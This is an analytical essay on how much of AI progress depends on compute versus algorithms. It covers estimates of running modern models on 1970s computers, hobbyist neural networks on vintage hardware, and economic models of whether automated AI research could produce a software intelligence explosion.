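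The study's experiments only weakly support the argument. The study compared networks of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and did not test mixture-of-experts models or the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Two variants of attention made the smaller network less efficient and left the larger one's efficiency roughly unchanged. One of them mainly saves memory when a finished model is in use, a benefit that training loss doesn't measure. Three refinements that supposedly help equally at every scale together improved efficiency 3.5-fold in the smaller network but only 1.8-fold in the larger.

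Critics replied that Josephson had confused the scale at which a method yields gains with the scale needed to discover it. They pointed out that the transformer and mixture-of-experts models first appeared in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute for every training run in the original transformer paper and got 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100, a common AI chip, could do that in about eleven hours at its full rated speed. Sanderson and colleagues themselves accept that researchers may first find such methods in small experiments.

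Barnett examined 36 inventions used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even if nobody could have used more compute than it took to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost none, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently. These figures include only published experiments, so they leave out failures and many later tests on larger models. Among the inventions that did need significant compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. According to Josephson, "small" experiments at leading companies may now use hundreds of chips.

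### Payoff, discovery and recognition

People in this dispute mix three claims: an idea needs compute to be useful, researchers need compute to discover it, and they need compute to recognise its importance. Neural networks are a good test of each claim because their main ideas are much older than the machines that made them so useful.

There is strong evidence that algorithmic advances become more useful with more compute. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network on a workstation to read handwritten digits, and it was already good enough for reading postcodes. AlexNet, which recognised a thousand kinds of object in photographs in 2012, was a much larger network of the same basic type, trained on graphics chips with more than a million images.

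Discovering these algorithms took far less compute than making them valuable. Frank Rosenblatt simulated his perceptron, a simple network that learns from examples, on an IBM 704 in 1958. Between 1970 and 1986, researchers worked out backpropagation, the standard way to train networks with several layers. Sanderson and colleagues trace mixture-of-experts models back to 1991. These examples are chosen with hindsight and leave out the many old ideas that never succeeded. Still, they show that an idea can come decades before the computers that make it valuable.

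Picking out the good ideas is harder, and compute helps a great deal with it. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers may also abandon a method that would have done well in a larger model. Forethought argues that more compute makes such methods harder to miss. For example, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 today.

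Careful small experiments can replace some of this compute. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight chips and showed that the transformer's line was steeper. Their projection for 2017 was within a factor of four of other estimates, but they already knew which two designs to compare.

Compute-optimal training is a less encouraging case. Kaplan and colleagues studied scaling systematically in 2020 but gave mistaken advice, which later researchers blamed partly on the small size of the models in that study. At 10^19 FLOP, their recipe and the corrected one are almost equally efficient, so a direct comparison at that size would have shown little difference.

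Barnett expects that limits on compute alone would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think they might slow it substantially. They disagree partly because Barnett counted how many inventions researchers could still have developed under a limit, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much those inventions helped at different scales.

### Learning methods on a one-MIPS computer

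In the symbolic era, methods that needed scale had no visible advantage. In 1958 the IBM 704 ran both Rosenblatt's perceptron, which learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or right, and Wang's theorem prover, which proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test problems. Nobody could have concluded from those results that learning networks would eventually do better than hand-written rules at most tasks.

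If the lines fitted by Gundlach and colleagues are extended to smaller amounts of compute, they cross at about 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM is more efficient than the transformer. A computer doing a million operations a second would take nearly four months to reach that point. The lines are unreliable so far below the compute used in the experiments, but a researcher in 1976 could plausibly have tried a transformer and found it no better than the alternative. The transformer's ability to process many tokens at once would not have helped either, because a PDP-10 did one calculation at a time.

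AI programs had nearly constant computing power from 1960 to 1990, so the period is also a long test of directed technical change. Researchers adapted with methods that suited small machines, such as Harpy's precomputed network and DENDRAL's rules for discarding molecules. These methods worked well in narrow areas, but adaptation was not enough in robot vision, where Moravec had to leave promising ideas for his cart untested.

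Alpha-beta pruning succeeded on small machines even though its benefit depended on scale. Programmers could recognise its value without a fast computer because they could prove that it never made the chosen move worse and calculate how the saving would grow with search depth. Neural networks had no comparable theory, so a researcher who believed in them in 1976 could only predict that they would do well on much larger machines.

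## How much of modern AI could run on a 1970s computer?

McCarthy thought in 1976 that a PDP-10 could match human intelligence if somebody knew how to program it. Nobody can test that directly, but developers now know roughly how much computation and memory modern AI programs need, so we can at least compare those requirements with a PDP-10's capacity.

### A factor of three trillion

A 1-MIPS computer that runs day and night for a year executes

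1 million × 31.6 million seconds = 3.16 × 10^13 instructions

If each instruction counts as one FLOP, a training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 3.2 × 10^12 times larger. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of g every year. Closing the gap then takes

log(3.2 × 10^12) / log g years

Researchers estimated that the compute needed to pretrain a model of a given capability fell threefold each year up to 2023. If that rate continued, it would take 26 years, until about 2052, before a PDP-10 could train the equal of a 2026 model in one year. At the sixfold yearly reduction Epoch AI estimates for more recent models, it would take 16 years, until about 2042.

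Changing how long the computer runs, or how many instructions a FLOP takes, moves these dates by only a few years:

| Assumption | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year at 1 MIPS, 1 instruction per FLOP | 26 years | 16 years |
| 30 years at 1 MIPS (1960 to 1990) | 23 years | 14 years |
| 1 year at 1 MIPS, 40 instructions per FLOP | 30 years | 18 years |

The figure of 40 instructions per FLOP comes from a real program. Yeo (2025) ran a language model with 260,000 parameters on a 66 MHz 486 under DOS and got 2.08 tokens a second. A model needs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so the processor did about 1.1 million FLOP a second. Judging by the speed of other 486s, it executed about 46 million instructions in that time. Yeo adapted the program in a weekend, and careful tuning would probably reduce the number of instructions per FLOP.

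The yearly rates are a much weaker part of the calculation, because no law guarantees that the savings will continue. Researchers would have to repeat the estimated 22,000-fold gain of 2014 to 2023 almost three times. Much of that gain also came from the transformer, which on Gundlach and colleagues' lines would save less than a factor of two at 3 × 10^13 FLOP. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the advantage of modern chess engines likewise shrinks on computers as slow as the 386 PCs of the 1980s, since no program can do much on a very slow machine. A task may also need some minimum amount of computation, and nobody knows that minimum for most of what language models do.

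### An answer in five days

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. A model with a billion parameters, which is small today, needs about two billion FLOP per token. A PDP-10 would take 33 minutes per token at one instruction per FLOP, or 22 hours at 40 instructions per FLOP. A 200-token answer would therefore take between five days and six months. McCarthy had asked Moravec to process a single picture in two days, so by his standard five days would be slow but reasonable.

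Memory is a separate limit from speed, because a program without enough memory may not run at all, while one on a slow processor just takes longer. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rated computers and animals by both speed, in MIPS, and memory, in megabytes. A large PDP-10 had about one megabyte, or 8 million bits. The table assumes that each parameter takes four bits, a common way to shrink a model to run on a home computer.

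| Parameters | Size | Compared with a 1 MB PDP-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 (Yeo's model) | 0.13 MB | An eighth |
| 1 billion | 500 MB | 500 times |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 3,500 times |
| 1.6 trillion (a very large open model) | 800 GB | 800,000 times |

A billion-parameter model could still have run from disk. Large disk drives of the late 1970s held a few hundred megabytes and could read roughly a megabyte a second. The model would have filled two or three of them. Reading all of it once for each token would have taken about eight minutes, less time than the arithmetic. So a well-equipped computer centre could have run a small modern language model if somebody had supplied the trained parameters.

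### Facts and procedures

Better algorithms can reduce memory use only so far, because a fact that doesn't follow from other facts has to be stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. If it could be any of about 500 years, recording it takes about 9 bits, since 9 bits can distinguish 2^9 = 512 cases. A million unrelated founding years would take 9 million bits, more than the PDP-10's entire memory.

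Neural networks don't store knowledge as efficiently as their memory allows. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that a model stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up 8 bits. A perfect method could store at most four times as much in the same memory, which is tiny compared with the factor of three trillion in compute. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would leave less room for improvement.

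Compressing the parameters themselves also has a drawback. In the experiments in *Linger and Lose* (2026), small models with very low-precision parameters could lose facts about individual people while keeping the general pattern of the sentences. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) predicts that a model that stores more independent facts in the same memory recalls each one less accurately.

Reasoning may differ from factual knowledge, because a short procedure can solve an unlimited number of problems. Wang's theorem prover had about 1,000 lines. To look for this difference in modern models, Li tested 100 open models of various sizes and release dates on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. At a given size, factual scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam that depends more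 on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month.

Li's comparison is good evidence that today's training methods don't store facts more compactly than those of two years ago. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because newer models may have trained on more questions like those in the exam, or spent longer on each answer. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found a similar but less clear pattern. Within a family of models, knowledge rose more consistently with size than reasoning did, and models with three or four billion parameters already reasoned competitively. Even at four bits per parameter, a three-billion-parameter model would take up 1,500 times the PDP-10's memory. Nobody knows how much of that space the reasoning needs, because the same parameters also store the model's knowledge of facts and language.

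McCarthy's position could mean that a PDP-10 could have reasoned as well as a person, or that it could also have known as much. Nothing measured so far refutes the claim about reasoning, but nobody has written a program that comes close to confirming it. The claim about knowledge fails if the machine's main memory has to hold as much as a modern language model does. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with seven billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. That is 1,750 times the PDP-10's memory.

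McCarthy could reply that the facts don't have to be in main memory. Fourteen billion bits would have fitted on perhaps six to nine large disk drives, where a program could look them up. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a smaller model with access to search did much better on short factual questions than a larger model without it, but also that a model needs some knowledge of a subject to search well. Common sense is the hard case, because it is neither a list of unrelated facts nor an obviously short procedure. It might fit in a megabyte if most of it follows from a few principles, but not if it consists of millions of separate observations about how things behave.

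### Small networks on old computers

Hobbyists have put neural networks on many old machines. HarryR's *Z80-μLM* is a 40 KB chatbot written for the Z80, a processor from 1976. It sorts the three-letter pieces of the user's message into 128 groups and largely ignores their order, so it tolerates misspellings but confuses "open the door and turn on the lights" with "turn on the door and open the lights." *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*, a summary by adunk, describes a transformer running on an ordinary Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. Yeo's larger story model also runs on that computer, but only with 2 MB of extra memory, according to Hackaday's *LLM Ported To The C64, Kinda* (2025).

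The story models run at a tolerable speed on 1990s PCs. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* also estimates that a billion-parameter model on a Pentium II would take almost two minutes per token, extrapolated from tests of a part of the model that fitted in memory.

| Network | Computer | Parameters | Speed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z80-μLM | Z80, 4 MHz | – | About 100,000 multiply-and-add steps per character | Replies of one or two words |
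| Small transformer | Commodore 64, 1 MHz | 25,000 | 60 seconds per token | – |
| Story model | 486, 66 MHz | 260,000 | 2.1 tokens per second | Very simple stories |
| Story model | Pentium, 200 MHz | 15 million | 0.43 tokens per second | Simple stories |
| Story model | Pentium II | 15 million | 1.03 tokens per second | Simple stories |

Tiny 2.1, a chatbot from November 2026, gives a good idea of how much knowledge such a small model can hold. August (2026), in *Not-So-Large Language Model Fits On A Floppy Disk*, reports that it has 367,000 parameters, needs 540 KB of memory and holds 3,500 facts. It makes up answers to questions outside those facts. Landymore (2026), in *We've Found the Only Good AI Chatbot*, describes a session in which it correctly answered that whales are mammals, but also answered that 17 times 23 is 96 and that the king of France was "Antarce Newton." The 486 it was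 written for can do the multiplication in a single instruction. Stored as plain text at 50 characters each, the facts would need 175 KB, compared with 380 KB for the network's parameters.

None of these language models can converse about toy blocks as well as SHRDLU did in 1970 with 360 KB. Hand-written rules are still hard to outperform for dialogue on a machine that small.

Chess is an exception because it needs very little knowledge of the world and one network can evaluate every position. hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, would have a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, well above Kasparov's level. Stockfish 8 needed only about half the compute to play equally well.

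### Watson's score in nine gigabytes

The small models that come close to IBM's Watson at answering *Jeopardy!* clues are still enormous by 1970s standards. Watson ran on 90 servers when it beat two champions of the television quiz in 2011. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that fits in a 9 GB file, correctly answered 67% of 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the show. Watson scored 75.4%, but on a different and much smaller set of clues. On a sample of 1,384 clues with more lenient marking, Qwen2.5-14B scored 71.5% and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.9%.

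Qwen2.5-14B also answered 65% of clues broadcast after its training data ended, so it had not simply memorised the show. The clues in the 2011 contest were new to Watson too, so Noever and McKee can't be right in arguing that it would have scored zero on clues written after it was built.

The model has about 14 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, its training compute was

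6 × 14 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

A 1-MIPS computer would take about 48 billion years to train the model, more than three times the age of the universe. Producing one token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so the same amount of computation could instead have produced 54 trillion tokens of answers.

### Running a program and finding it

In *ATTN/11*, the programmer dbrll went further than the other hobbyists by training a transformer on a real PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The transformer has 1,216 parameters and learns to reverse a list of eight digits. An ordinary program can do that in a few lines, but the network has to learn from examples where each digit should go.

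dbrll's first version, in the language Fortran, would have taken about 6.5 hours to train, an expensive amount of time on a shared machine. Choosing a separate learning rate for each part of the network reduced the estimate to 2.5 hours. dbrll then rewrote the program in the computer's own instructions, replaced decimal arithmetic with whole numbers and looked up exponentials in a table. The final version trains in 5.5 minutes, about 70 times faster than the first, and uses 19.2 KB of memory.

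Researchers in the 1970s had a computer that could train a transformer. They didn't have the design, which dbrll took from work published in 2017, or the modern software dbrll used to test the arithmetic before writing the final program. By Barnett's total, a 1-MIPS computer would have needed 1.3 million years to repeat the training runs in the original transformer paper.

The other small programs also fit on old machines because much faster computers had already done most of the work of creating them. HarryR's chatbot learned its parameters on a modern computer, and the project includes tools that use large language models to write training examples. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 wrote the code for Tiny 2.1, and Opus 5.5 trained it.

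The training data didn't exist either. Qwen2.5's 18 trillion training tokens come to about 70 terabytes of text, which would fill more than 200,000 disk drives of 300 MB each. The Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English for computer research in the 1970s, had about a million words.

A program's ability to run on an old computer is poor evidence that anyone could have developed it on one. The chess engine that could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop was developed through years of testing on much faster computers. A researcher who understood a task well enough, however, might have managed without experiments or data, as Wang did with the theorems in *Principia*.

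## What does the split imply for how fast AI could take off?

Finding a program usually takes far more computing than running it, so a hardware overhang can last for decades before anyone exploits it. AI systems that could do research might shorten the search. Each improvement would let the same chips run more of these systems, which might find the next improvement sooner. People have argued since the 1960s about whether such a loop would make progress accelerate sharply or gradually stall. The record of past progress in algorithms and hardware is some of the best evidence they have.

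### Sudden ideas or many small gains

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" (quoted in Cunningham et al.). Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in the 2000s. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) cites a 2008 post that describes recursion as giving an AI the task "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". Yudkowsky believed that human-level AI needs very little compute, so a few new ideas could suddenly make it cheap, and the project that found them could leave everyone else behind without buying any hardware. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), he argued in 2013 that the explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds".

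The economist Robin Hanson, who had also criticised Moravec's estimates, debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008. Hanson thought intelligence depends on many separate methods and pieces of knowledge, so he expected progress to come from many small gains by many teams, with no single discovery putting one project far ahead. He also thought hardware determined how fast AI improved. Katja Grace's survey of six fields found that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, and Hanson suggested that the two contributions were similar because faster machines let programmers try better algorithms.

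Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, another researcher who studies AI forecasts, argued with Yudkowsky in a series of written discussions in 2021. They expected fast progress but no sudden jump, because a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first. They also pointed out that a software lead can be measured in compute. In chess, 20 years of other people's programming was worth about 50 times the compute, or about 22% more each year, so a rival one year behind could catch up by buying a computer that much faster. A one-year lead in language models is worth more, perhaps three to ten times the compute, but a rich competitor might still be able to buy that much.

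Those averages come from fields where many people made steady improvements, while Yudkowsky's argument is about exceptions. One exception is Wang's theorem prover, which came two years after the Logic Theorist and was about 2,400 times as efficient on one theorem. But it worked so well because propositional logic has a simple structure, and nobody knows whether research has a comparable shortcut. None of these programs helped write its successor, so a forecast also needs a model of the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI.

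### When does the loop speed up?

Suppose a company has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, and the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes only three, they need six weeks, and progress is speeding up. The pace stays the same if it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling took.

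This example comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. The general version is an equation that economists use for research of all kinds:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

- **A** is the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how quickly it rises.
- **R** is research input, such as the number of researchers.
- **λ** (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1 and measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
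- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve software at half the percentage rate once it is twice as efficient.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = R^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, A^β rises while R^λ stays the same, so growth slows. Companies have avoided this so far by hiring more people and buying more compute.

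Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A:

g = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a month. Eth and Davidson worked out the cases where r is 0.7 and 3.

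| r | Days for each of the first five doublings | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 32-fold in 300 days, then slower |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | About 4,000-fold every year |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | Infinite after about nine months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | Infinite after less than three months |

Efficiency can't become infinite, so the model must fail before then. In the top row, AI could improve 32-fold within a year even though progress is slowing down. Eth and Davidson think that is roughly as fast as recent progress from software and hardware combined.

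### Estimating r from past research

Nobody has to wait for automated researchers to estimate r, provided that past research by people followed the same equation. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast. That means λ times the growth of R equals β times the growth of A, so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

In this model, r is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in research input. If both triple every year, r is log 3 / log 3 = 1, the value that Cunningham and colleagues use. With the same growth in research input, r is 2.1 if efficiency grows tenfold, as Epoch AI guesses, and 0.37 if it grows 1.5-fold. The uncertainty about algorithmic progress is therefore large enough to change whether the model predicts an explosion.

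Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's research, as collected by Forethought and by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision | 1.3 to 1.4 | 0.7–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
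| SAT solvers | 3.5 | – |

A high r means that efficiency grew quickly compared with research effort, so even a field that moved slowly can have a high r if its effort hardly grew. Effort is also hard to measure, because a count of researchers leaves out their experience and the compute they used.

Eth and Davidson put r for AI software as a whole at about 1 to 4. They reached this range by raising the efficiency estimates, which leave out new abilities and most improvements made after pretraining. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would be fixed. Both adjustments are guesses, and each can change r by a factor of about two.

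### How many years of progress in one?

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after a company fully automated its AI research. They assumed that it could replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They varied three quantities:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2- to 32-fold | 8-fold |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
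| Room for improvement before efficiency reaches its limit | 10^6- to 10^16-fold | About 10^10-fold |

Thirty systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person do 900 times as much thinking as one person, yet the median speed-up is only eightfold. The systems would duplicate work and have to share the same chips for their experiments.

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would be. For compressing the same amounts into less than four months, the chances were about 40% and 10%. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and had little confidence in the exact numbers.

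The split between algorithms and hardware determines how much software progress equals a year of total progress. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software had supplied half of recent progress. With hardware fixed, all progress must come from software, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress. At eight times the usual speed, that takes nine months. It would take less than six months if software had supplied 80% of past progress, and almost two years if it had supplied only 20%.

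Fitting three years of progress into one year therefore requires little or no acceleration after the initial jump. Fitting in ten years of progress requires 20 years of software progress, which would take two and a half years at a steady eightfold speed. To finish in one year, the loop would have to speed up considerably or the initial jump would have to be larger.

These simulations hold compute constant after full automation, but companies would probably keep buying chips. Davidson's earlier model included hardware growth and started at an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. According to a summary in the LessWrong post *the ai explosion might never happen*, the model's median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

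### More tasks or cheaper work

The simple equation treats many weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would match one of the best AI researchers. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it can do with a given amount of compute on the tasks it has mastered.

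An explosion needs AI both to learn new tasks and to become more efficient. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of the tasks instantly and at no cost, but people still had to do the rest. If every project needs these tasks in fixed proportions, the same people could finish at most ten times as many projects. If AI instead learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, a company would have to spread the same chips over more work.

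Each kind of progress has its own r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls, with most weight on the compute needed to run a model. The average was a 2.51-fold saving a year, while the number of researchers at leading companies grew about 2.36-fold:

ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07

Tadepalli measured capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the growth that came from extra compute, Tadepalli got a central value of 3.45 for r.

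Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of progress fast enough: an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of simulations that produced an explosion, using ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and not the probability of one. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations is more robust. The capability estimate depends on METR's tasks having roughly the same mix of lengths as real AI research, which nobody has shown.

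The model could also overstate or understate the chance of an explosion. It leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent one. It also assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, and it treats better-than-human judgement about what to research only as extra efficiency, so it doesn't cover an explosion driven by full automation or exceptional research judgement.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

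AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as for their own computation. If the number of these systems grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments.

Davidson and Houlden include this by making research input depend on labour, L, and research compute, C:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

With compute fixed, only labour grows with A, so r becomes αλ/β. In the formula Tadepalli used in the dispute with METR, α, the exponent on labour, was 0.55. If λ/β were 1.5, fixing compute would reduce r from 1.5 to 0.83, turning a predicted explosion into a slowdown. For r to stay above 1, λ/β would have to be at least about 1.8.

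But better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a test model takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many tests. If the compute needed for every useful experiment fell as fast as A rose, the effective amount of research compute would grow as fast as labour, and r would return to 1.5. The value of r therefore depends on whether useful experiments need less compute as algorithms improve or have to stay as large as the models they are meant to improve.

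In 2024, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for its final training runs. That would have been enough for only nine experiments each as large as those runs combined, but for 9,000 at a thousandth of that size. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. However, predicting how a known design will scale is easier than recognising which of many new designs will do well at a large scale.

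The equation above also assumes that labour can always make up for a lack of compute, if inefficiently. In a stricter version, each idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, so extra researchers eventually add nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which version is more accurate, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that researchers and compute could readily replace each other in one specification, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of the best models. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would provide much better evidence but be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much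 more progress they would make with twice the people, twice the compute or both.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways AI researchers might get by with less compute. They could check experiments for mistakes before running them, stop each one as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on improvements that don't need large training runs. They might even give up training and design AI systems explicitly, as the symbolic programmers did. This was McCarthy's hope in 1976, except that the programmers would now be far more numerous and far faster. Nothing rules it out, but people tried it for decades and succeeded mainly in narrow fields, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

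Training time also limits the speed of the loop. The largest runs last for months, and a round can't take only a week if each new generation takes three months to train. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a factor of ten for building a better model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the time each round takes as a neglected part of the problem, and finds that runaway growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. If each round takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, but progress could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger gain than the last.

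### Harder ideas and a ceiling

The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is already part of r, through β. A critic who cites it against an estimate of r above 1 therefore has to show that this difficulty will grow faster than it did in the past.

One reason to expect this is that some large gains can be made only once, such as removing duplicate pages from training data or correcting the balance between model size and data. Another is that efficiency has a limit, even if nobody knows where it is. As software approaches that limit, r must fall to zero, because no amount of research could improve software beyond it.

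Davidson and Houlden estimated how far AI is from the limit partly by comparing it with people. They assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research would take 10^28 FLOP to train. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second, and 30 years is about a billion seconds, so a person may need around 10^24 FLOP to grow up and learn a profession. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Davidson and Houlden thought better data and learning methods could raise efficiency well beyond the human level, but called this a massive uncertainty.

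In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. In the median case, r starts at 1.2 and efficiency can improve 10^10-fold, or about 33 doublings. Each doubling lowers r by 0.036, so r drops below 1 after five or six doublings. Progress would speed up until software was about 45 times as efficient, then start to slow. At the recent pace of AI progress, with effective compute growing about tenfold a year, a 45-fold gain takes less than two years. So in the middle of their range, most of the extra speed comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop.

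Progress may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues describe a growth spurt, in which AI rapidly improves one part of a process but not the others. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use 50 units of compute. If AI makes one step 100 times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, a reduction of only about half. Further work on that step could save at most another 0.5 units. Spurts seem most likely in work that computers can check with little compute, such as making existing code run faster. A new kind of network is harder to check because its value may appear only after a large training run.

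### Correcting for growing compute

Some past efficiency gains appeared only because training runs kept growing. They raise the measured growth rate of A and so inflate r, but they would not recur with fixed hardware.

Davidson agrees with this objection but thinks the effect is probably small. The size of the error depends on how much compute grew between the two models in the comparison. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for a company that trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026:

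1. The company asks how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. The answer is 10^26 FLOP.
2. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an apparent efficiency gain of about threefold.
3. To remove the effect of larger training runs, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP.
4. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

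Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress over short periods, as in steps 1 and 2, and that their estimates are therefore only slightly too high. But a slight error matters when r is close to 1. Lowering the estimated gain from threefold to 2.5-fold multiplies r by ln 2.5 / ln 3, or 0.83, which would reduce Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 to about 1. An r of 2 would fall to 1.7, which still implies acceleration.

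Published estimates that compare models many years apart need a larger correction. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on work by Gundlach's team, report growth of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold a year at a small one. Using the lower rate would cut r by more than half. That correction may be too large, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would already be working at today's scale, not that of ten years ago.

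Training a model with the new algorithms and last year's compute doesn't remove every effect of growth in compute either. The researchers who developed those algorithms still had this year's larger stock of chips for experiments. They may also have found easy improvements that no one had looked for, because no one had trained models that large. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would eventually run out of these easy improvements too.

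### Is today's loop strong enough?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He points to sharply diminishing returns and to the exponentially growing resources that companies need just to maintain the pace of improvement. Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, still expects AI to keep improving extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.

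Naam uses a model from Cunningham and colleagues, who reached a milder version of the same conclusion. They multiplied the strengths of three links:

- **From research to efficiency:** r, which they take to be 1.
- **From efficiency to ability:** a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the ECI.
- **From ability to research:** the percentage by which each extra ECI point raises research productivity, which they had to leave open.

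For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research productivity about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point. After Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points, its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That would be only 9% per point even if the engineers' figure were accurate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high.

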